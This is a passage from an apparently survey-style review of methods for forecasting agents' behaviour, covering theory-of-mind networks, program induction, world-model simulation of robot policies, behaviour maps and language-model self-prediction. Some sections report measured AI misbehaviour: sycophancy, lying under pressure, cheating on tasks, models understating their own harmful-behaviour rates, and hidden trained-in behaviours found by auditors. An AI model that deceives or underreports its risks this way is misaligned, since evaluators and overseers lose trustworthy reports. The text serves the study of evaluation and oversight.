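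The best-known experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In that test, a child watches someone leave an object in one place. Another person moves it while the first is away, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. In the maze version, an agent saw its favourite object, walked off to reach a required subgoal, and then had to come back. As it reached the subgoal, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened outside its view, the agent headed for the old location. ToMnet predicted this even though its input included the whole maze, and therefore the new location. However, it also predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent could not have seen.

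More surprisingly, the pattern was much the same when the training data contained no swaps. Ordinary runs presumably provide enough evidence, because an agent with a small window also ignores objects it has not found yet. The forecast therefore worked in a situation absent from the training logs. This evidence is limited, because the swaps took place in the same kind of maze with the same kinds of agents, and Rabinowitz and colleagues worked only in grid worlds where the forecaster could see everything.

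### Writing the agent down as a program

ToMnet needs records of many similar agents. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, avoid this by taking the prior from a language model. Their method, ROTE, gives the model about 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and asks for short Python programs that could have produced them. It usually collects 30 candidates and gives each a weight

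w(program) ∝ prior(program) × Π_t P(a_t | o_t, program).

ROTE weights each program in proportion to its prior multiplied by a factor for each observed action. The prior is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. Each program outputs one action for each observation o_t. If that matches the agent's real action a_t, the factor is 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for noise. Otherwise, it is ε divided by the number of other actions. ROTE then runs the programs on the current observation and takes a weighted vote.

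At the junction, one candidate might be "always turn left" and another "turn left at green, otherwise right". Both fit a green-only log equally well, so their relative weights depend only on the prior. The forecast for blue therefore comes from the language model's sense of which program is more natural. Longer programs tend to get a lower prior because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. (It isn't a prior in the strict sense, since the model has already read the log when it writes the program, so the same evidence counts twice.)

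Jha and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent. The first, set in a grid world with coloured blocks, were ten hand-written scripts for behaviours such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. The second were ten people acting out the same scripts as they interpreted them. The third were language-model agents doing chores in a household simulator, where the task was to predict the next tool, such as "pick" or "place", but not the object.

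| Agents and task | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Language-model agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

Direct prompting asks a language model for the next action. AutoToM uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, then looks for the action that fits them. The percentages are each method's best result across three small open-weight models. ROTE's result is also the best of four variants, which gives it a slight advantage. The gaps are still large, and on human players direct prompting and AutoToM did no better than guessing. ROTE also beat behavioural cloning on all three, even though the cloned model for the scripts had trained on hundreds of runs by the same ten agents.

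Jha and colleagues call ROTE human-level at predicting people's actions, because 25 human forecasters predicted the next action about as accurately. Although average accuracy was similar, ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people were better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or someone collecting pink blocks. The human forecasters had an advantage because they saw three earlier runs by the same agent.

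Programs may also carry over to new places, since "walk until you hit a wall, then turn" makes sense in any maze. To test this, Jha and colleagues showed ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent in one grid and had it predict ten actions in a different one, using the same programs and weights. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid but still more accurate than every rival. Reusing programs also saves time, because they take a while to write but almost no time to run, whereas direct prompting needs a new answer from the language model for every step.

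Some of the programs are partly random rather than fixed scripts. One published example has the agent pick up a block if it is standing on one and otherwise move in a random open direction.

### Predicting negotiators from a table

Shapira and colleagues study agents that bargain in ordinary language. In their bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In their negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a single item. The forecaster sees up to 16 games the target agent has already played, and predicts whether the agent will accept the current offer or what it will offer next. The forecaster can't query the agent or read its prompt.

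The prior comes from a tournament between 13 language models from six providers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all had the same instructions and differed only in the underlying model. The targets were 91 agents from a student hackathon, all built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite with different harnesses. Some teams wrote elaborate prompts and others added hard-coded rules. The targets are less varied than their number suggests, because they came from 34 teams and each team's revised versions count separately. The test is still demanding, because it requires generalizing from agents that differ in their model to agents that differ mainly in their harness.

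Shapira and colleagues represent each decision as a row in a table. The row holds the state of the game, recent offers and responses, a compressed version of the messages, and a marker for the agent that made the decision. Further columns come from the "Observer", a small language model that reads the game so far as if it were about to make the decision itself. The researchers discard its answer and keep the activity of its hidden layers. TabPFN, a network pretrained to fill in missing table entries, then uses up to 3,000 rows from the tournament and the target agent's own rows to predict the new decision without retraining.

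They measure accept/reject forecasts by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the forecaster scores a randomly chosen accepted offer higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose the accepted offers scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rejected ones 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't measure what share of the forecasts are right, or whether offers given a 70% chance of acceptance are accepted about 70% of the time.

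With 16 observed games, the best version reached an AUC of 0.83 in bargaining and 0.85 in negotiation. Dropping the Observer's columns lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.05, and prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash for a forecast gave an AUC 0.06 to 0.07 below that of the full method. Observations helped more in bargaining, where the AUC rose from 0.67 with no games by the target to about 0.75 with four. In negotiation it was already 0.81 with none, so most of the information useful for forecasting was common to the whole population.

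The agent marker matters for the same reason. Without it, TabPFN cannot distinguish the target's rows from those of the 13 tournament models. Removing it lowered the bargaining AUC from 0.83 to 0.78 but the negotiation AUC by only about 0.01.

The Observer's columns improved forecasts of the next offer in bargaining, cutting the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. They made no clear difference in negotiation, because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

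### Why direct prompting did worse

The simplest explanation is that the prompted model had less information. Its prompt contained the target's earlier games but none of the 3,000 tournament decisions. With no earlier games by the target, its AUC in negotiation was 0.49, no better than chance, while the table method scored 0.81. The comparison mostly shows the value of population data, which is hard to fit into a prompt, and doesn't show that language models are bad at predicting other agents.

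The prompted model also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which Shapira and colleagues turned off to save money. They then tested it with reasoning on only five target agents per game. Reasoning raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86 with eight observed bargaining games, matching the table method, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 with 16 negotiation games. Five agents are too few to establish whether reasoning helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might well close some of the gap.

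A model also loses information when it turns what it has computed into an answer. The Observer's own probability of accepting was a poor forecast of the target's decision, with an AUC of 0.59 in bargaining and 0.46 in negotiation for one of the small models. Adding that probability to the game data improved prediction by about a point or less, while adding the hidden activity instead raised the bargaining AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. The hidden layers evidently hold information about the situation that is missing from a single accept-or-reject answer. The loss was greatest for numerical forecasts. For the typical agent, the prompted model predicted the next bargaining offer less accurately than if it had always given that agent's average offer.

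More recent models have a related weakness. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play repeated hide-and-seek against algorithms whose exact beliefs and probabilities they knew. When they told it what the opponent currently expected, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 test decisions, up from 67% when they didn't. It found inferring the opponent's expectations from the history much harder. Asking it to write down the opponent's belief before forecasting made no reliable difference, and the beliefs it reported were less accurate than a constant guess.

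Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model to forecast the opponent's probabilities. Its mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 when its input left out the opponent's type and settings. Extra training in which half of the examples omitted these details reduced the error on forecasts from history alone by 32%, compared with the same amount of extra training that always included them. Identifying an opponent from its behaviour therefore seems to be a separate skill from predicting one whose type is known, and a model needs training in it.

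### Beliefs and desires as separate outputs

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with variables that represent what the agent wants, which ToMnet and TabPFN lack. The agents are simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food or study. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each trip, it picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. Because the pedestrians are simulated, their true preferences and beliefs are available as training labels.

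The model gets ten past trips, five recent trips and the beginning of the current one. From the past and recent trips, it estimates the pedestrian's preferences and which places they believe are open. If someone who used to visit a café every day has stopped going, they may think it is closed. The part of the model that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current path. This restriction, called a bottleneck, lets us edit the estimate of a belief and see how the forecast changes.

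The model was trained on 2,040 trips by 15 simulated pedestrians. Halfway through a trip, it predicted the right destination 36% of the time, both for these pedestrians and for 15 new ones. A random guess would be right 4% of the time, and always guessing the pedestrian's most visited place was right 12% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 15% for new ones. So the model transferred to unfamiliar pedestrians, although the same simulator generated both groups using the same rules.

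It is less clear that the bottleneck itself improves forecasts. Doering and colleagues compared it with a model that had the same training labels but could use all its internal information to predict the destination. In the main experiment, the bottleneck model did better when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training, by 52% to 44% for familiar pedestrians who had completed their trips. But in a robustness check with five training runs per model, on familiar pedestrians and familiar combinations of beliefs, the unrestricted model did better, averaging 25% to the bottleneck model's 20%. They therefore argue for the bottleneck because it makes edits possible, rather than because of its accuracy.

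The edits work much better for preferences than for beliefs. For example, replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone looking for food moved the forecast towards food places. Across all categories, such swaps raised the new category's probability by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points, and by more than 30 with idealised preferences. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have dropped to zero, because nobody in the simulator walks to a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief part of the model changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

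Part of the reason is that "closed" labels were rare, since pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 places were closed. With many more closures in the training data, the model's F1 score for identifying them, which combines missed closures and false alarms, rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Forecasting real agents would be harder still, because real logs don't include labelled beliefs, and many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour.

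### When the new agent breaks the assumption

Each method fills the gaps in the observations with an assumption about the new agent. ToMnet and the table method assume the agent comes from a population like the one used in training. ROTE assumes a short program describes the agent, and the pedestrian model assumes the agent sensibly pursues one goal at a time from a known list.

ToMnet's random agents show how large the error can be when a forecaster has trained on the wrong population. A forecaster trained on the near-deterministic species sees one left move and predicts another with 96% confidence. If the agent belongs to the other species, it will repeat the move only 25% of the time on average. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested such mismatches and found that ToMnet's forecasts got worse by about as much as the formula implies. More observations would correct the error, but only for situations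 like the ones observed.

The negotiation study is more encouraging because its method worked on harnesses that were not in the tournament, but averages can hide failures on individual agents. For some hackathon agents, the method's forecasts of the next offer were so extreme on a few game settings that Shapira and colleagues reported medians instead of means. Someone dealing with a particular agent can't assume the method will predict it as well as the median result suggests.

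ROTE's assumption fails for a truly random agent. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at every junction and happens to turn left 12 times out of 20. With ε at 0.1, the likelihood of the program "always left" is about 6,600 (9⁴) times that of "always right". If those are the main candidates, ROTE will predict left with nearly 90% confidence, although the true probability is 50%. A program that tracked the coin's real odds would fix this, but ROTE calls for programs with definite outputs.

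The assumption also fits agents with goals less well, but for a different reason, which is that their next action depends on things a fixed routine may leave out. Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs into a strict list of states and transitions cut accuracy in predicting the household agents from 54% to 44% with their main language model. With another model, the strict format scored higher, 51% to 44%, but the margins of error were wide, so it is still unclear how much structure is too much.

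Doering and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a pedestrian deliberately takes misleading routes, its path no longer indicates its goal. If it wants something outside the six categories, the model cannot predict that goal. It will still spread its probability over the 24 places, and nothing in the forecast would reveal the mistake.

We can catch some of these failures by holding back a few of the observed runs and scoring the forecasts on them. With 16 games by a new negotiator, for instance, we could adapt the model to 12 of them and test it on the other four. If it scored badly, we would have a reason to distrust the prior. Even a good score would support the forecasts only for games like those 16.

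## How much does access to the agent itself improve predictions?

Developers and auditors often have access to more than an agent's records. They may be able to read its internal computations, run it in a simulated world, score it on recorded histories or, if it is a language model, ask it what it would do. Chung and colleagues compared forecasts that used the first two kinds of access with forecasts from the visible situation alone, all in the same game.

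### Reading the plan

Chung and colleagues trained four agents to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agents choose their moves in different ways. MuZero uses a hand-designed search to try out sequences of moves in a learned model of the game. Thinker also has a learned model, but it learns how to search as well. DRC has no such model, yet it plays better with more computation before each move, which suggests that some kind of planning happens in its hidden layers. IMPALA is an ordinary network that shows no sign of planning.

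A separate network for each agent was trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's next five moves, then tested on new levels. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. Given only the current position and move, the network predicted MuZero correctly 40% of the time. Adding the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most in its search raised this to 87%. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per move.

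Some errors remain because MuZero searches again before every move and may end up with a different plan. Thinker's plans improved the forecasts by a similar amount. For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor received hidden-layer activity instead, which improved the forecasts moderately. That activity may contain a plan, but Chung and colleagues point out that it may also just be a more convenient description of the position than the raw image.

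The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tested whether the predictor could tell if the agent would step on it within five moves. Hidden activity from DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because training doesn't push a network to track something that never affects its reward. Internal information from MuZero and Thinker did help, partly because the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole image, including features that don't matter for reward. The DRC and IMPALA result is a drawback for safety work, since the reward often doesn't account for harmful side effects.

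MuZero's plan is easy to use because it is already a list of moves. A language model's hidden activity has to be translated first, and so far that has not worked as well. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read this activity help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program whose function had parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

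The forecaster was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the original exchange and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that turn hidden activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its forecasts, and the same was true of forecasters from two other companies. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. In cases where the edit made a difference, one tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

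Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those audits, a concept that appears in the hidden activity but not in the prompt often reveals the behaviour, and such a concept is easier to spot than a causal link. Chung and colleagues' predictor also learned what an agent's hidden activity meant from thousands of examples, while Opus had to interpret the tools' output without such training. The hidden activity may therefore contain the information even though current tools don't extract it.

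### Running the agent in a learned world

In their other approach, Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned model of Sokoban and gave the simulated run to the predictor. The forecasts were more accurate than those based on the two agents' hidden activity, and even more accurate than the forecasts for MuZero and Thinker based on their plans. The learned model was very close to the real game and the agents always took their most probable move, so the simulated run was almost the same as the real one.

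Chung and colleagues did not simulate the two planning agents, so their results don't show that simulation beats plan-reading on the same agent. Simulating five steps of a planning agent would require a world model that stays accurate for about ten, because the agent looks ahead at every simulated step.

They then made the world model worse in three ways:

- They shrank the network, and it began to show impossible events, such as a box going through a wall.
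- They had the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random. The world model could predict only a single outcome, so the player gradually faded from its images.
- They displayed the player up to one square away from its true position, and the player disappeared from the predicted images altogether.

Forecasts of the next five moves generally lost less accuracy when they relied on a plan than on a simulated run. A simulated agent reacts to whatever the world model generates. If the player has vanished from the image, the agent faces a situation unlike any in its training, and its next move is weak evidence of what it would do in the real game.

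A plan made with the same poor model can still be a good forecast, because the agent uses the plan. If MuZero's model wrongly allows a box to go through a wall, MuZero may well walk up to the box and push, and the plan correctly predicts those moves. Chung and colleagues add that MuZero's search depends more on good reward estimates than on accurate images, and that planning agents can adapt to a flawed model during training. Neither approach was consistently more robust for the blue square, probably because a poor world model gets the event itself wrong.

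These results come from one game and four algorithms, with a single trained agent per algorithm in the degraded conditions. Chung and colleagues also doubted that simulation would work for agents that see through cameras, such as self-driving cars, because the world model would have to generate realistic camera images. Since then, several groups have built video models that do this for robots.

### Testing robots in generated video

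To test a robot policy this way, we give it a real image of the starting scene, and it chooses a short sequence of movements. A video model generates what the robot's cameras would show, the policy responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, compares such tests with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to follow robot movements and show four camera views at once. In familiar conditions, the simulated tests ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates.

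The team also used an image editor to add things to the starting scene that the policies had not seen in training, such as new objects, soft toys or a coloured cloth in the background. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulation correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and distracting toys the least, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also showed how the policy failed. In one case, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

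This is much like showing the maze agent a mock-up of a blue sign. The video model still has to generate a convincing brush, but it can learn from general video as well as robot recordings.

The same technique let the team look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one simulated scene, a policy told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. Both behaviours also occurred when the team staged the scenes with real props. However, the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and the video model struggled with contact between the gripper and small objects and, in one video, added an object that had not been in the scene.

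Other video models have overestimated how often robots succeed. *BWM* (2026) tested one policy on six tasks, with 25 real and 25 simulated runs of each. The policy succeeded in 51% of the real runs, but a world model trained only on successful runs predicted 87%, and three rival world models predicted between 78% and 93%. Adding failed runs to the success-only model's training data lowered its prediction to 59%. Before that, the model had no examples of a ball rolling past its target, for instance, and predicted that the robot would push the ball into the box 96% of the time, compared with 32% in the real runs.

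Some of the improved model's errors cancelled out in the overall average. On individual tasks, it was off by about 15 percentage points on average, but with only 25 real and 25 simulated runs per task, even a perfect simulator would be off by about 11 points by chance.

Two other papers address the problem of imaginary successes. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data and reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across three policies and four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) finds that its baseline world model often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though the paper measured this error against a physics simulator instead of real robots.

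Most of these studies emphasise correlation. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real success rates for a world model trained on a robot's undirected play, and *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.99. A correlation shows whether policies that do better in reality also do better in simulation. Adding 30 points to every predicted success rate wouldn't change it. A high correlation therefore helps us choose between policies, but we can't tell from it how often the chosen one will fail.

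*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, but its world model was given the sequence of actions from each run. This tests whether the world model can predict the results of those actions. A forecaster needs to know whether the policy would choose the same actions when it sees generated images instead of real ones, and this setup doesn't test that. *DreamTrue* also used given actions.

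A world model that ranks policies correctly can also stop doing so when its settings or the policies change. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models on three robot policies. With only two sampling steps for video generation, some of the models reversed the real ranking of two policies, Octo and OpenVLA. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a version that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated world.

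Realistic-looking video isn't enough either. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected simulated robot runs from a public competition and had people grade how well each matched the real outcome. World models with more stable backgrounds tended to get worse grades, with a correlation of −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but shows none of the effects of the robot's actions. They also found that general video generators often start with plausible images and then drift over 40 seconds, as small errors carry over into later images.

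### Placing agents on a map

Scoring an agent on recorded histories doesn't require a world model. Fujikawa and colleagues use such scores to build an Agent Behavior Map, which places agents close together if they are likely to take the same actions in the same situations.

The map starts from a fixed set of trajectories, which can come from any agents. At each recorded step, the harness of the agent under study builds its usual input from the history, and the language model assigns a probability to the action that came next. We take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the agent's average log probability. This removes any overall tendency to assign recorded actions high or low probabilities and leaves a pattern across situations. Each of the 100 models in the main experiment has a list of 10,388 numbers, one per recorded step.

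The distance D between two agents is the root-mean-square difference between their lists. Fujikawa and colleagues use it to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' trajectories. If P_i and P_j are the probabilities that agents i and j would produce a given run, the divergence is the average of log(P_i / P_j) over runs by agent i. It is zero if the two agents behave identically. For agents that are nearly alike,

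KL ≈ (T/2) × D²,

where T is the average number of steps in a run.

Suppose two agents each pass the junction once, and we score them on many runs by the first agent. If the first agent turns left 50% of the time and the second 60%, the true divergence is 0.0204 and the formula gives 0.0206. If the first stays at 50% but the second turns left 99% of the time, the true divergence is 1.61 and the formula gives 2.64, because squaring the differences exaggerates the large ones here.

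This probably explains part of the overestimate in the eight-model experiment, where the map ranked the pairs almost correctly but overstated the gaps by a median factor of 7.5. Another possible cause is that the recorded histories differ from those each agent would reach on its own. Fujikawa and colleagues prove bounds on the error, but these are useful only for agents that are already close.

Agents near each other on the map also behave alike when they run. On ALFWorld, the household game that supplied the recorded histories, an agent's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of other agents, by 0.88 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.65 for the five agents with the closest success rates and 0.40 for the five closest in size. The map therefore captures something about how agents play as well as how often they win.

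The map is less reliable for forecasting an agent's success in other environments. Forecasts based on an agent's nearest neighbours reached a correlation of 0.88 on ALFWorld but only 0.28 on the web tasks of MiniWoB++. A regression that used the whole map did better on MiniWoB++, but not as well as model size. The regression beat model size on TextWorld (0.77 to 0.71) and BFCL (0.69 to 0.48), and combining the map with model size gave the best average across all four benchmarks.

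The map can also help with agents that nobody has scored yet. Fujikawa and colleagues added parts to a harness, such as a tool that retrieves earlier steps or a stage of written reasoning. Each addition shifted an agent's position on the map, and two additions together shifted it by roughly the sum of their separate shifts. On a benchmark called τ-bench, the predicted and measured shifts had nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction. On ALFWorld, the median was only 0.63.

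Scoring requires the probability that a model assigns to a text chosen by the forecaster, and many commercial services don't provide this. The map also can't show differences in situations that the recorded histories never reach. Two agents that behave differently only at blue signs would have the same position on a map built from histories that contain only green signs.

### Asking the model itself

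A language model can also forecast its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of the answers they would give to a prompt, such as the third letter of the response or whether it would favour a short-term option. They trained one model on records of its own behaviour to predict its answers, then trained a second model on the same records to predict the first model's answers. If the records contained everything useful for prediction, the two models should have done about equally well.

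Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, even when the other had been trained on that behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap, and the outside model's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. After further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour. But the advantage was limited to simple cases. The models failed to predict properties of longer answers, and they had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user.

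In an online discussion of the work, *llms can learn about themselves by introspection*, one sceptic suggested that the trained models treat the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this prompt?" and work it out. That would be a good objection to calling the ability introspection. For a forecaster, it would mean that the model predicts its answer by working it out internally, which is a good method when the answer is short. It would also explain why the model fails on long answers.

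A second objection is that the outside model was too different from the one it had to predict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that models trained on different data may each predict themselves best without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what a model's greater similarity to itself would explain. If similarity explains the advantage, a closely related model should predict the model almost as well as it predicts itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* still concludes that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned concepts, but it does not conclude that they are aware of how they process anything.

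*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives the most useful standard for a forecaster, which is that a model with privileged access to its internal state should outperform another model that has the same outside information. Results from 2026 are mixed on whether models meet it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But explanations from a more similar model might have helped just as much. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, and each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself.

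The results may differ because the tasks do. A model can probably work out the third letter of a short answer while reading the question, but predicting how an edit would change a long answer requires something closer to writing both answers.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest test, with nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested nine language models, three of them both with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in different situations and correlated these rates with various forecasts. To score well, a forecast had to identify the situations in which the model was most likely to misbehave.

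| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

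Extra information improved predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. A model's answers about AI agents in general also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself, and the largest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. For harmful behaviours, the rates models gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for a generic agent, so an evaluator who relied on self-reports would tend to underestimate the risk.

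How well other models' behaviour predicts a given model's depends on how much the models have in common. The correlation was 0.83 on a test of ability, where models find the same subjects hard, but −0.09 on a test of whether agents violate policies, where almost all the predictable variation was specific to each model. Although self-knowledge would be most valuable on the second test, models' forecasts of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.11 there, even with the exact questions. Part of the difficulty is that the questions show only how an agent's interaction begins, so the model must also predict what happens later.

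Training a model on its own behaviour made it better at predicting that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing an earlier version of itself. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

Blandfort and Pawar also ran each model on newly generated scenarios that resembled the test situations. This was their most resource-intensive method, but the average correlation was only 0.14, and showing the scenario generator the exact test questions did not help. The method worked much better on one test of harmful behaviour by agents, with a correlation of 0.56. Access to the real model is evidently of limited use if the invented scenarios miss the details it responds to, which is a reason to start from real conversations where possible, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI.

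## Does a simulator learn the agent's goals or only its habits?

Suppose an agent always turns left at a junction, and the exit has always been on the left. The agent may be heading for the exit, or it may have a habit of turning left. Both rules fit the log equally well, so we can't tell from a simulator's accuracy on the log which one it has learned. But if someone moves the exit to the right, the two rules predict opposite turns.

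To find out what simulators learn, researchers have looked inside trained models for variables that might represent a target, a position or a player's skill. They mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict such a variable from the model's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the model's predictions change to match.

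### MemoryDT

Bloom built MemoryDT, a small decision transformer, to study agent simulation. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes the task. An agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor to a fork with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and earns a reward for going to the object that matches the one it started beside. That first object is the instruction, and the agent normally sees it only at the start. The task has four versions because only the instruction and the arrangement of the two targets vary.

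Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent until it solved the task reliably. He then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them at temperature 1 and the rest at temperature 5. Temperature controls how randomly the agent chooses. An agent that picks one of two actions 99% of the time at temperature 1 picks it only 71% of the time at temperature 5. The noisier episodes gave the simulator, MemoryDT, examples of mistakes and recoveries. MemoryDT has three layers and takes the last nine steps as input.

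Given a high return-to-go, MemoryDT follows a fixed routine with great confidence. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and walks forward. When the return-to-go is 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

Bloom also overrode the model's actions to take it off its usual route. After a turn at the fork, the model almost always walked forward, even if it had favoured the opposite turn a step earlier. This looks like a habit, since an agent seeking the matching object would turn round. In one of the four versions, though, a high return-to-go left the model unsure at the fork. Its most likely actions then turned it back until the instruction came into view and took it to the correct object, as if it were checking a forgotten instruction. But the information was evidently already available, because with a return-to-go of 0 the same model turned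 towards the wrong object 88% of the time without looking back. Bloom did not explain the contradiction.

When the agent is off the routine and the return-to-go is 0, the model's probabilities spread over many actions, including useless ones such as "drop". Bloom interprets this as a shift towards simulating the noisier agent. The mixture formula for unlabelled agents implies the same shift. Before any action, an episode has a two-thirds chance of coming from the temperature-5 agent. With the 99% and 71% figures above, a single wrong move raises that chance to 98%. The record doesn't show that a person made the wrong move, so the model treats it as the agent's own. A low return-to-go also makes the noisier agent more likely, because that agent fails more often.

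The useless actions come from the original agent's training, which included a small bonus for behaving randomly. The agent learned to collect this bonus with actions that barely reduced its other rewards. MemoryDT reproduces this side effect of training along with the rest of the agent's behavior.

Bloom's post leaves a direct comparison between MemoryDT and the original agent as future work. Without it, we can't say whether the original agent also walks on after a wrong turn or only MemoryDT does. If the original agent would have turned round, MemoryDT is wrong in the kind of unusual situation where a forecast would be most useful.

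### Decoy keys and balls

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey examined how the model encodes what it sees. Each possible item, such as a key on a particular square, has its own learned vector, and the model's input for a scene is the sum of the vectors for everything in view. Bloom and Bailey found the direction along which the vectors for keys and balls differed most, using only the squares where the instruction can appear. That direction accounted for about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of square. Nothing in the input format labels an object as the instruction, so the model had learned to treat a key on different squares as the same instruction, and likewise a ball.

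To test whether the model uses this "instruction feature", they left the real instruction in place and added two decoys of the opposite kind, on squares where the instruction would appear from other viewpoints. No training scene looked like this. They measured how far the decoys shifted the model's preference between left and right, where 0 matches the original scene and 1 matches a scene with the real instruction swapped. Most pairs of decoys scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest scored 0.92. Changing the feature directly, without decoys, produced a very similar pattern. The decoys also worked on a second transformer trained on the same episodes.

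The results were less consistent for single decoys. In one case, a key on one square scored 0.43 and a key on another scored 0.03, although the theory predicted equal effects. With one arrangement of the targets and a high return-to-go, reversing the feature did not reverse the turn. MemoryDT therefore only approximates the rule "go to the matching object".

Bloom and Bailey make a good case that the model represents the instruction and uses it at the fork. Their tests provide less evidence about the original agent, which has a different kind of network and may not add up objects in the same way. They did not report trying the decoys on it. If the original agent ignored the decoys, a forecaster relying on MemoryDT would predict a failure that the agent doesn't have.

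### Avoiding obstacles, and avoiding the goal

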